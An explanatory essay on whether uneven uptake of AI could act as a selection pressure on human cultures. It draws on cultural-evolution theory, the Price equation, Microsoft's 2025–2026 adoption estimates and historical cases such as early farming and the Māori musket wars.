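# AI adoption as a selection pressure on human cultures and values

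## What it means for AI uptake to select among cultures

Cultural evolution is the study of how languages, norms, beliefs and techniques become more or less common as people learn them from one another. It is relevant to AI because people, communities and countries take up AI at different rates. If heavy users have different values from everyone else, and heavy use makes them richer, more numerous or more admired, AI could change the mix of human cultures much as farming once did. Some languages, norms and values would gain ground and others would lose it, without anyone having argued for the change. In biology, a selection pressure is a circumstance that favours some variants over others. The hypothesis that AI uptake is such a pressure requires many things to be true at once.

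The mathematical theory dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and separately Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the models of population genetics to things that people learn. Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from others, by teaching, imitation and similar means, and that can affect what they do. That definition is fairly typical of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). Researchers can therefore speak of cultures competing without supposing any genetic difference between the people involved. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) gives the example of a girl of Japanese descent who grows up in California and learns Californian English, while her cousin in Japan learns Japanese.

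### The vocabulary

A cultural variant is a value, norm, word, language or practice that people learn from others and that has alternatives. Driving on the left is a variant because a country can drive on the right instead, as Sweden has since 1967. Transmission is the passing of variants between people, including any changes along the way. For example, a guest might taste a friend's dal and cook a similar one at home with more cumin. People can also learn variants from an AI model.

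Cultural selection occurs when a variant becomes more common because its holders gain numbers, wealth, prestige or reach. A plumber who answers the phone on Sundays gets more work and trains more apprentices, and some years later more of the town's plumbers do the same. Drift is change that comes from chance rather than advantage. For example, a surname can disappear from a village because the last couple who had it were childless.

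In payoff-biased copying, people copy those who are visibly doing better. A beginner at a tennis club who doesn't know why the champion wins copies both her grip and her habit of bouncing the ball four times before she serves. In cultural group selection, variants spread because the groups that hold them grow, absorb other groups or attract imitators. If a supermarket chain prospers because its staff greet every customer, the greeting can spread when the chain opens branches, when it buys a rival and retrains the rival's staff, or when other chains copy it.

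Selection doesn't necessarily improve a culture, because norms can spread and become established even when they leave the people who adopt them worse off overall. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* takes this point from the biology of arms races. For example, once every plumber in town answers the phone on Sundays, they have all lost their day off without gaining any extra work.

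### The chain

For AI uptake to select among cultures, five things have to hold together:

1. Cultures differ in their values.
2. Those differences affect who takes up AI.
3. Uptake brings its users numbers, wealth, prestige or reach.
4. Those gains spread the users' culture.
5. The people who learn that culture keep its values.

If any link is missing, there is no selection, however strong the others are. For example, uptake might depend only on income and broadband, and if neither were related to values, the gains would not depend on people's values either. The gains might also go to the companies that sell the models instead of the adopters, or competition might pass them on to customers everywhere.

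Even large gains need not spread a culture. Nettle points out that prestige and family size may be inversely related in modern industrial societies, so that the people with the most imitators have the fewest children. A culture can therefore gain members through imitation while losing them through low birth rates, and anyone who tests the hypothesis has to specify which they are measuring. Finally, learners may adopt a culture's AI tools without adopting its values.

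### Values that come along for the ride

The word "affect" in the list is slightly too strong. A value only has to be common among people who take up AI, whether or not it causes them to do so. If the early heavy users in some country happen to be secular city-dwellers, and they prosper, their secularism may spread too, even though it has no effect on how well they use a chatbot. Researchers call this cultural hitchhiking.

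*Cultural linkage* (Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler, 2019) simulates hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it is linked to a useful one. Each simulated person holds several traits, and links between traits form and break at random. Somebody who copies one trait from another person also tries to copy everything linked to it. People choose whom to copy by looking at others' overall payoffs, but they cannot see which trait produced a payoff. In the hitchhiking runs, one innovator starts with the best variant of a useful trait and a rare variant of a second trait, while everybody else starts with the worst variant of the useful trait. When links are common, the rare variant can spread because people copy it along with the useful one.

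Links at a middling frequency reduced the variety of traits in the population even when nobody was copying success. Growing uniformity is therefore weak evidence of selection.

Links between cultural traits are not entirely random. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how beliefs and tastes spread in packages. In the United States, belief in human-caused climate change tends to go with support for gun regulation. This link comes more from political history than from logic, since Margaret Thatcher, a conservative, voiced strong concern about the climate in the 1980s. AI use could become part of such a package, and people would then adopt or abandon it for reasons that have little to do with how much it helps them at work.

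A cultural trait can spread by accompanying a useful practice, and how far it spreads depends on how people come to adopt that practice. Archaeologists see this in early farming, which carried with it pottery styles that did nothing for the harvest. Carrignon, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking*, distinguish spread by population growth, in which farmers outnumber their forager neighbours and take their pots with them, from spread by learning, in which foragers take up farming themselves. They discuss an earlier model by Ackland and colleagues in which rough terrain stops the farmers' advance. The foragers on the far side learn to farm but not to decorate pots, and a lasting cultural boundary forms where the farmers stopped. In Carrignon and colleagues' own simulations, the outcome also depended on details such as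 which spouse moved after marriage and whether the newcomer relearned local habits.

People can buy an AI subscription without marrying, moving or meeting anybody who already has one, so AI spreads more like a farming technique on its own than like farmers who bring the technique with them. Values therefore seem less likely to hitchhike with AI than they were with wheat, unless they are built into the product.

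### Who gains, and what people come to believe

AI may well transmit values itself, because AI models produce text and people learn from text. So discussions of AI and culture often treat two effects as one. AI use changes which groups gain, while AI output also changes what people believe and how they write, whether or not anybody gains.

A firm in Lagos that drafts its letters with a chatbot may win more contracts, hire more people and find imitators, which spreads the firm's habits. Its staff may also begin to write like the chatbot, which replaces those habits. These two effects work against each other here, but in other cases they can reinforce each other.

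*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), the fullest account of AI within cultural evolution, is mostly about AI output. It argues that intelligent machines alter variation, transmission and selection, the three ingredients of cultural evolution.

Their clearest case of new variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that no professional expected, including one that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose abruptly after the match. Some of the players' new moves differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's, so the players were not only copying the program.

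Chatbots now help transmit culture by teaching, summarising and editing. Brinkmann and colleagues think this could help preserve documented knowledge and even revive dying languages. They also warn that models work poorly for communities with little training data, so routine copy-editing could gradually remove what is distinctive about those communities' writing.

Selection runs in several directions. Recommendation systems select what people see and whom they meet. The users who benefited most from the "who to follow" feature on X (formerly Twitter) were already the most popular. People also choose among models by cost and usefulness, and human annotators' ratings of a model's answers shape what the next version produces.

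The effect of AI use on who gains receives much less attention. Brinkmann and colleagues remark that workers who learn to collaborate with language models may outperform those who do not, which would speed up adoption. They also note that selection already acts on companies, universities, cities and nation states, and could continue to once intelligent machines augment them. These remarks cover the third link of the chain and part of the fourth. But they don't address whether the winning workers and nations hold different values from the losing ones, which the selection hypothesis depends on.

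Measuring how AI output affects culture will not get easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. Researchers use language models to measure what people think, while the same models help shape it. The three argue that this makes forecasts of where a culture is heading worse, even as the measurements improve.

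### The Price equation

A formula from evolutionary biology keeps the two effects in separate columns. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it around 1970. In words, the change in the average of some trait equals a selection term plus a transmission term. In symbols, following Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

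Here z is the share of a group that holds some value, and z̄ is its average over all groups. A group's relative influence, w, is its share of the later population divided by its share of the earlier one, so w averages 1. Δz is the change in z inside a group. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when the groups that hold the value more widely also gain influence. E(w Δz) is the average change inside groups, weighted by w.

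Each group counts in proportion to its influence, so the later average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the earlier average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since w averages 1, E(z) equals E(w)E(z), so the first two terms are E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and a value is held by 70% of people in the group that adopts AI and 30% in the other, for an average of 50%. If AI then raises the adopters' influence by 10%, they get a weight of 1.1 against 1 for the other group, and the weighted average becomes (1.1 × 70 + 30) ÷ 2.1, or about 51%. Now suppose that using AI also changes the adopters a little, and 2 in every 100 of them drop the value.

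| What happens to the adopters | Selection (points) | Transmission (points) | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence grows by 10% | +0.95 | 0 | 50.95% |
| Influence grows by 10%, and 2 in 100 members drop the value (70% falls to 68%) | +0.95 | −1.05 | 49.9% |
| Influence grows by 10%, and 2 in 100 of the value's holders drop it (70% falls to 68.6%) | +0.95 | −0.73 | 50.2% |

A loss of about 1.8 percentage points among the adopters is enough to cancel the gain. The gain was small even though the groups started far apart. Had they started at 55% and 45%, the same growth in influence would have moved the average by only a quarter of a point. A modest change in AI users' beliefs can therefore outweigh the effect of a sizeable income advantage.

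In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied the same way whatever its content. Nettle's main argument is that nobody can assume this for culture. He simulated a population of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learns from five singers in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, along almost identical curves. In the first, selection drives the change because simple songs attract more learners. In the second, there is no selection, since learners pick teachers at random, but they occasionally forget a surprising turn in a song. In the third, selection favors complex songs because virtuosos attract the most learners, but those learners forget even more.

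If the values of heavy AI users became more common over the next twenty years, that alone would not show that selection was the cause. One would also have to know who influenced whom, and what the learners did with what they learned.

### Does anybody copy culture?

Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, has long objected that people mostly rebuild culture rather than copy it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes who writes down the correct spelling of a word that the lecturer misspelled on the board. A child learning the word "red" settles on the red that her visual system makes most salient, as other children do, rather than averaging the samples that adults point to. Sperber calls the points on which such rebuilding converges "attractors".

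On this view, *Cinderella* has survived because narrators find the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother memorable and put them back in each time, not because anyone repeats the tale faithfully. This is a problem for the selection hypothesis, because if people everywhere reshape the values they learn into the same few forms, then which cultures AI enriches has little effect on which values survive.

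Joseph Henrich and Boyd answered with a model, which Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) retell in words in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*. In the model, people think of the moon either as a being with intentions or as a big rock, and any idea in between tends to shift towards one of these two attractors. If people who think it is a rock are even slightly more likely to attract learners, this selection leads the whole population to that view, however strong the pull of the other.

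Nicolas Claidière and Sperber replied that the result depends on two convenient assumptions: that success favours a belief that is itself an attractor, and that nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. Without those assumptions, selection and attraction both shape the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing than the argument it answers, and treat the balance between the two forces as something to measure case by case.

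Few measurements separate selection from transformation. In experiments by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas, people remembered the disgusting parts of stories better than the rest, and they also preferred to read and pass on the more disgusting stories, so both forces favored the same content. Acerbi and Mesoudi judge that selection had the larger effect there. Nettle, looking at a wider set of experiments in which each person retells what the last one produced, gives transformation a very large role. Part of the disagreement comes from how finely one describes the variant. Tellers pass on the bare plot of *Cinderella* almost intact but change the sentences. Likewise, "look after your parents" may pass intact from one generation to the next while each generation remakes the rule about which daughter does it.

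Attraction, then, does not refute the hypothesis. The transmission term of the Price equation measures rebuilding in a consistent direction, so the objection means only that this term may be large. With AI, it may well be. Claidière and colleagues include features of people's surroundings among the things that can make their rebuilding converge, and a chatbot that millions of people consult on the same questions seems to be such a feature.

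### Is "the successful spread" an empty claim?

The other objection is that the claim is circular. If "successful" means "spreads", then "successful cultures spread" is true by definition and explains nothing. Biologists faced the same complaint about the survival of the fittest, which Pence and Ramsey say threatens to reduce to the survival of those that survive. *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes this objection to memetics, the theory that ideas replicate as genes do, because memetics doesn't explain why some ideas outcompete others.

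The Price equation defines selection, but it is an identity that holds for any change, so predictions have to come from somewhere else. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to know this.

The usual answer in biology, which Pence and Ramsey credit to papers from the late 1970s, is to define fitness as a tendency to survive and reproduce, not as the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was no fitter. The equivalent for culture is to name the advantage in advance and measure it by something other than spread. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* mentions food intake and energy efficiency as stand-ins for fitness, but concedes that fitness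 remains under-theorised in the field.

The gain from using AI could be measured in output per hour, income or the survival of firms. The argument is not circular, because this gain and the spread of AI users' values are separate steps. If AI users grew rich for twenty years but their values did not spread, the hypothesis would be false.

A culture's advantage still has to be explained historically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a criticism by Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin that evolutionary accounts of culture leave out power relations. The criticism has some force here, because a few companies and governments decide who can buy advanced chips and in which languages models work well. A community disadvantaged by those decisions may fall behind regardless of its values.

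It is also unclear whether anyone can count cultural descendants. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend cultural fitness against critics who think the concept is incoherent. Nettle is more doubtful, because influence often runs both ways. One person suggests an idea, another drafts a paper about it, and the first reads the draft and changes her mind, so neither is the ancestor of the other's view. He allows that inheritance describes some traits reasonably well, such as the sounds of a native language, which children acquire early and seldom change. It describes moral judgements and political preferences much less well, because people revise those throughout their lives in conversation with others. The selection hypothesis is therefore easier to test on languages than on the values that people argue about.

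## Who uses AI and who does not

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency. The adoption rate was 28.8% in the Global North, which means rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and New Zealand, and 16.2% in the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. Microsoft tracks adoption across 147 economies and released its latest figures on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

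The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of AI use, at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway were all just under 50%. The United States, where many of the leading models come from, was 21st with 33.0%, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site. IT Home gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which is the first-quarter figure Microsoft published in May in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). InfoQuest and the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) both report 73.3%.

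Uptake is therefore very uneven. Whether it is uneven along the lines of people's values is much harder to establish.

### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft doesn't ask people whether they use AI. Many Windows computers send the company diagnostic data, known as telemetry, from which it can identify visits to AI sites. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn these visits into national estimates:

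AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first factor covers 19 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Midjourney. The second corrects for people who have no computer. The third adds people who use AI on their phones, on the assumption that AI use divides between phones and computers the same way as overall web traffic.

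Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit a chatbot and that half of its people have a computer. The desktop estimate is then 20%. If phones carry three quarters as much web traffic as computers, the mobile estimate is 15%. Some people use AI on both, so Microsoft multiplies the two shares to estimate the overlap (3%) and subtracts it, for a total of 32%. This probably overcounts slightly, because people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on another, which makes the real overlap larger.

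When fewer people than average in a country share telemetry, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average, which affects comparisons between cultures. In parts of Europe, most users refuse to share it. A country with half the average sharing rate gets an estimate that weights its own data and the world average equally. If its data show 40% and the world average is 15%, the published figure is 27.5%. People who refuse telemetry may well care more than others about privacy, and that concern might affect whether they use AI, so the error could be largest where the concern is most common.

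Another limitation is that some countries share a pooled estimate. Misra and colleagues had enough data to estimate rates separately for 111 economies and used regional averages for the rest. They assigned Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger the same rate, 8.71%, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether cultural differences among those four countries affect uptake. The data are also thin for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China.

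Finally, some of the link between wealth and AI use comes from the formula itself. Countries with more computers per person get a higher multiplier, and richer countries have more computers.

### The gap, the ratio and the number of users

*Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that AI adoption rose by 1.8 percentage points in the Global North and 1.0 in the Global South during the second half of 2025. Relative to where they started, both grew by about 8%. Microsoft describes the divide as widening and adoption in the North as growing nearly twice as fast, which is true when growth is measured in percentage points.

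The table uses Microsoft's published rates, and the last two columns are an illustrative calculation from them. The three rates for each period imply that about 79–80% of the world's working-age people live in the South, which gives the South's share of users.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio | South's share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 69% |
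| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 69% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 69% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 68% |

The gap has grown by more than a quarter, but the ratio has hardly changed. About two thirds of users have lived in the South throughout the period. Which number matters depends on what is competing.

If whole blocs of countries compete, the gap in adoption between them matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises each user's influence by 10% and does nothing for anyone else. The North's influence then grows by 2.88% and the South's by 1.62%, which gives the North a relative advantage of about 1.2%. At the adoption rates of early 2025, the advantage would have been about 1.0%.

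This is far smaller than in the earlier example of two equal groups, where full adoption by one group raised the average share of people holding a value from 50% to 50.95%. If the two groups adopted AI at the rates of the North and the South, the average would rise to only 50.12%. Most people in both blocs still don't use AI, which dilutes any effect on the blocs as a whole.

If the gains go to individual users, the number of users matters more. Most of the winners would then live in India, Brazil, Indonesia and other countries of the South, and selection would favour whatever sets these users apart from their neighbours. The South's share of users stays the same as long as population shares and the ratio of Northern to Southern adoption rates hold steady, even if the gap in percentage points widens.

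If AI adoption in the South keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 rate in 2028, roughly three years later.

### How much of the difference is access

Internet access appears to account for about half of the proportional difference in AI adoption between North and South. In the North 90.1% of people are online, against 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter adoption rates by these figures gives about 31% of internet users using AI in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.8 before the adjustment. The calculation is rough because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same people.

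Misra and colleagues made a similar comparison among countries, using the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among the 111 that had their own estimates. In those 15, 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people who were online, the rate was 23%, compared with 20% in the other countries. Counting only internet users raises the rate from 10% to 33% in Pakistan and from 12% to 34% in Zambia.

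Misra and colleagues conclude that access is the main barrier to AI use and that demand already exists. That is probably right, but their comparison somewhat exaggerates demand. Where few people are online, those few tend to be richer, younger and better educated than the rest of the population, and such people use AI more everywhere. The next hundred million people to get a connection may be less keen to use AI, and Misra and colleagues warn that newcomers may have weaker digital skills.

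### Differences within countries

AI adoption can vary as much within one country as between the Global North and the Global South. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates adoption in every U.S. county. The rate was 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with small towns and 16.2% in rural counties, which is the average rate in the Global South.

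Age matters at least as much. Counties with the highest shares of 18- to 24-year-olds had more than three times the adoption rate of those with the lowest. Of the 15 counties with the highest adoption (leaving out very small ones), 13 were in the top 5% for their share of young adults, and many had a university nearby. County averages can't establish that the young people are the ones using AI, but surveys also suggest that use is higher among younger people. The Pew Research Center reported in March 2024 that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, but only 6% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2025 the figure for all adults was 34%.

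AI adoption was also higher in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower in counties with more jobs in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. These differences remained after controlling for age, income and how urban the county was.

County averages can mislead about individual occupations. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* compared each occupation's share of AI use with its share of American jobs, using data on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Health practitioners' share of use was only 0.2 times their share of jobs, even though counties with more health care jobs use AI more. The county pattern may arise because big hospitals tend to be in cities with universities, where other people use AI. Claude is also only one product, and doctors may prefer another.

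The same data show large differences between occupations that require similar education. Writers and media workers' share of conversations was 12 times their share of employment. The ratio was 5.5 for university teachers, 0.7 for lawyers and 0.3 for school teachers. These ratios describe tasks more than people, because Anthropic classifies conversations by the kind of work involved and usually doesn't know the user's job. A student who asks for help with a short story can count towards the writers' total.

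The pattern is still interesting for cultural evolution because writers and teachers pass variants on to many people. If the Claude data are typical, AI has spread much further in writing and university teaching than in schools, where children learn many of their habits and norms.

Microsoft's two studies estimate rates of AI use for places and don't record who the users are, so they can't show whether men use AI more than women, or whether churchgoers use it less than atheists. The ranking of American states gives a rough hint about religion and politics. Use was highest in Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey, and among the lowest in West Virginia, Maine, Montana, Mississippi and Vermont. Utah is one of the most religious states and Vermont one of the least, but Mississippi, which is also very religious, ranks near the bottom with Vermont. Both lists mix Republican and Democratic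 states. If religion or party has a strong effect on uptake, differences in age and city living obscure it in the state figures.

### Having access, using AI and relying on it

Microsoft's figures count all users equally, whether they asked a chatbot for a pancake recipe in April or ran a business with AI agents from April to June. The recipe is unlikely to bring anyone wealth or prestige, so the adoption rate is only a loose guide to who might gain from AI.

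In software, AI use has grown much faster than the world's adoption rate. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) associated with AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft. Over roughly the same period, the world's adoption rate rose by less than a fifth, from 15.1% to 17.8%. Most of the growth in this kind of work therefore came from heavier use and better tools rather than from new users.

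Access, use and reliance could also favour different groups. A farmer in Zambia with a cheap phone has access in principle. Her nephew at university uses a chatbot most weeks, and a programmer in Lusaka may depend on an AI agent for half her output. If the gains go mainly to people like the programmer, selection acts on the values of a much smaller and more unusual group than the one Microsoft counts. The adoption rate doesn't show whether the gap between North and South in that group is wider or narrower than 12.6 points.

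### Do values predict uptake?

The second link in the chain is the claim that differences in values correlate with differences in AI uptake. There are two ways to test this, each suited to a different question.

One way to compare users with non-users is to hold nothing constant, as the selection term of the Price equation does. Richer countries tend to be more secular and individualistic than poorer ones, and they also use more AI. So if AI users gain influence, secular and individualistic values are likely to spread with them for now, even if those values don't themselves lead people to use AI.

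Researchers can also hold income, age and internet access constant and see whether values still predict uptake. If secular countries use more AI only because they have better broadband, cheap phones and new cables could end the association between values and AI use within a few years. If people's values make them keener on AI, the association could last for generations.

Age complicates both tests. Young adults use AI more than older adults and often hold different values. Some of those values will change as young adults age, and some older adults will start using AI in the meantime.

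Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings on income per person and on AI use. Squaring this gives 0.69, so income accounts for about 69% of the variation in AI-use rankings. The remaining 31% is due to values, language, government policy, schools and measurement error, although some of the 69% may also be due to values that go with wealth.

Pairs of similar countries suggest that broad national values don't explain much of the remaining difference in AI use. The pairs below were chosen to illustrate this, and the figures come from the 2025 paper by Misra and colleagues.

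| Country | Income per person | Adoption rate | Rate among internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $87,925 | 45.3% | 45.7% |
| Denmark | $68,454 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Bulgaria | $15,886 | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| Romania | $18,404 | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| Morocco | $3,771 | 10.6% | 11.6% |

Norway and Denmark are both secular, trusting and individualistic by world standards, yet Norwegians were 1.7 times as likely as Danes to use AI. Bulgaria and Romania are neighbours with Orthodox majorities and a communist past, yet Bulgaria, the poorer of the two, had a much higher rate. Jordan and Morocco are both mostly Muslim monarchies with Arabic as an official language, but their rates differed by a factor of 2.4. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ireland have little in common culturally, and all three are near the top of the table.

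A comparison of six hand-picked countries can't rule out a modest effect of values across all 147. Microsoft's blending could also have distorted the European figures. If Danes tend to refuse telemetry, it would pull Denmark's estimate down towards the world average. But anyone who argues that religiosity, trust or individualism largely determines uptake would have to explain why such similar countries differ so much.

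Adoption also changes faster than values do. In China, it rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a cheap and capable model in January 2025. In South Korea, it rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. Koreans presumably did not become much more individualistic or tolerant of risk in a year. Values might still affect who responds first when a good product arrives.

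Attitudes to AI itself seem likely to predict its use better than general values do, but they don't always match it. Microsoft cites research showing strongly positive feelings about AI in Thailand, where adoption has grown quickly but was only 13.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* notes that US college students are among the most vocal about AI's risks and also among its heaviest users. People may use a tool they distrust because their classmates or competitors use it.

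The American county study comes closest to testing the effect of culture with other things held constant, though it had a different purpose. The researchers removed one state at a time and predicted adoption in its counties using only how adoption varied with age and city living in the rest of the country. For large counties, these predictions differed from the full estimates by an average of 2 percentage points. The distinctive culture of a state such as Utah or Vermont therefore seems to explain little of its adoption rate beyond age and city living.

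This result is weaker than it looks because the full estimates also rely on age and how urban a place is, so the two sets of numbers would agree to some extent anyway. In Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, the estimate comes almost entirely from neighbouring counties, age and how rural the place is. City-dwellers and young people also differ from others in religion and politics, so the effect the model associates with age and city living could be due to values. Misra and colleagues mention surveys showing that American communities differ in how much they trust and know about AI. They suggest that such attitudes may reinforce the gap between city and country, but their own model doesn't measure attitudes.

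Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries where most people speak low-resource languages, which have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Language is the only cultural trait for which Microsoft reports an effect after such adjustments. It is not itself a value, but people who share a language can also share values.

Microsoft's telemetry does not record users' values, such as whether they pray, trust strangers, like taking risks or put family before career. A proper test would ask the same people about these values and their use of AI, then compare people of the same age, income and education in the same town. Ideally it would use answers about values from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because talking to chatbots since then may have changed people's values. It would also need to ask how often people use AI and what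 for, since religious and secular people might be equally likely to have tried a chatbot but differ in whether they would let one do their accounts.

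## How earlier technologies gave some cultures an advantage over others

Earlier technologies also reached some peoples long before others, and several changed the mix of human cultures far more than AI has so far. Early farmers outnumbered their neighbours. Māori tribes with muskets drove out tribes without them. Printing presses spread the ideas of people who did not own one, and ploughs changed the people who used them. Scholars disagree about how much of each change the technology caused. In other cases, a technology spread without the culture behind it.

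### Farmers who outnumbered foragers

Between about 8500 and 2500 BC, people in at most nine parts of the world independently began growing crops and keeping animals. In *Farmers and Their Languages* (2003), Diamond and Bellwood argued that many of these farmers then spread outwards and took their languages with them. They credited farmers with three advantages. Farmland feeds far more people than the same area of hunting ground. Settled people can store food, and the surplus can support soldiers and officials. Farmers living close together were also exposed to diseases such as measles and smallpox, and so gained some resistance that foragers lacked.

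The spread of the Bantu languages in Africa is one of their two clearest cases. From about 2000 BC, farmers from what is now eastern Nigeria and western Cameroon moved east and then south across most of Africa below the equator, where they replaced or intermarried with the earlier inhabitants. Bantu is one of 177 subgroups of the Niger-Congo language family, but it now contains about 500 of the family's 1,436 languages.

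A language can travel much further than the genes of its first speakers. Suppose that each time the farmers advance, one person in ten in the new settlement comes from a local forager family and learns the farmers' language. Settlers get 90% of their ancestry from the original farmers after one step, 81% after two and about 1% after 44. Those last settlers speak the farmers' language and grow their crops, but they descend almost entirely from foragers.

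Diamond and Bellwood thought that something like this had happened in western Ireland, where an estimate from modern genes attributed only 1% of the ancestry to Anatolian farmers. Ancient DNA has overturned that estimate. In 2016 Lara Cassidy and colleagues published the genome of a woman who lived among Ireland's early farmers, near Belfast, more than 5,000 years ago. Most of her ancestry came from the Near East. Farmers had therefore migrated to Ireland, which strengthens the case that they displaced hunter-gatherers by outnumbering them.

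The evidence on language is less favourable. Wolfgang Haak and colleagues reported in 2015 that people buried in Germany about 4,500 years ago got roughly three quarters of their ancestry from herders who came from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas. Diamond and Bellwood had called it "perhaps even inconceivable" that steppe herders imposed their language on so much of Europe. Many researchers now think these herders brought the Indo-European language family, which includes English and Russian, to most of Europe. If so, nearly all the languages of Europe's first farmers have disappeared, even though those farmers had spread across the continent over some three thousand years.

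A language can also outlast the population that brought it. The first settlers of Vanuatu, in the Pacific, had almost entirely East Asian ancestry. Later migrants from the islands near New Guinea replaced most of that ancestry, but Cosimo Posth and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that people in Vanuatu still speak Austronesian languages, as the first settlers did.

Foragers sometimes took up farming or herding and kept their own languages. Diamond and Bellwood's best example is the Khoisan herders of southern Africa, who acquired livestock and pottery about 2,000 years ago. Ancient DNA has since shown that a herder buried near the Cape about 1,200 years ago had some East African ancestry, so some people probably arrived with the animals. The Navajo of the American Southwest, a clearer example, took up sheepherding between 1650 and 1700 and still speak Navajo.

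Such cases fit Carrignon and colleagues' distinction between farmers who move and foragers who learn. A language tended to spread with farming when its speakers moved too. It is hard to say how often that happened, because Diamond and Bellwood chose their examples partly because they were successful expansions. They acknowledge that some early farmers, including speakers of the Mixe-Zoquean languages in Mexico, stayed more or less where they were. They also leave open whether the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa, spread with farming or before it.

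### Tribes that armed first

Muskets changed the balance of power in New Zealand within a generation. Ngāpuhi, a northern iwi (tribe), had the most contact with European traders and so got guns before its rivals. The guns didn't help at first because they were unreliable and slow to reload, and a trained man with a club could do more damage. When Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle around 1807, Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional weapons overwhelmed them, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website.

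Muskets gave an advantage only in large numbers, and they were expensive. Around 1820 one musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*. Iwi grew extra food and prepared flax to pay for them. They also put captives from early victories to work in the fields, which helped pay for the muskets used in later ones. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 muskets, and over the next few years he led armies against iwi from Auckland to Rotorua.

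Ngāpuhi dominated from 1818 until 1825, by which time rival iwi (tribes) had muskets too. Māori also redesigned their fortified villages, or pā, to withstand musket fire. *War, migration, and change*, from New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, describes an arms race that continued until almost every tribe had muskets, followed by uneasy truces around 1830.

In *Musket wars*, Watters gives an estimate of 20,000 Māori killed, out of a population of perhaps 100,000. The historian Angela Ballara thinks early writers greatly exaggerated the deaths, which some put at 60,000 to 80,000 between 1820 and 1840. In one battle, at Kaiapoi, 300 to 500 people died, but reports gave the number as more than 1,400.

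Ballara also denies that muskets caused the wars. Māori had long fought over insults, land and old killings, and she argues they would have fought most of these wars anyway. Two of Hongi Hika's brothers had died in the defeat of 1807, so he had a traditional reason for revenge. Ballara and the historian James Belich give potatoes a larger role in the bloodshed than muskets, because surplus potatoes fed war parties on long campaigns.

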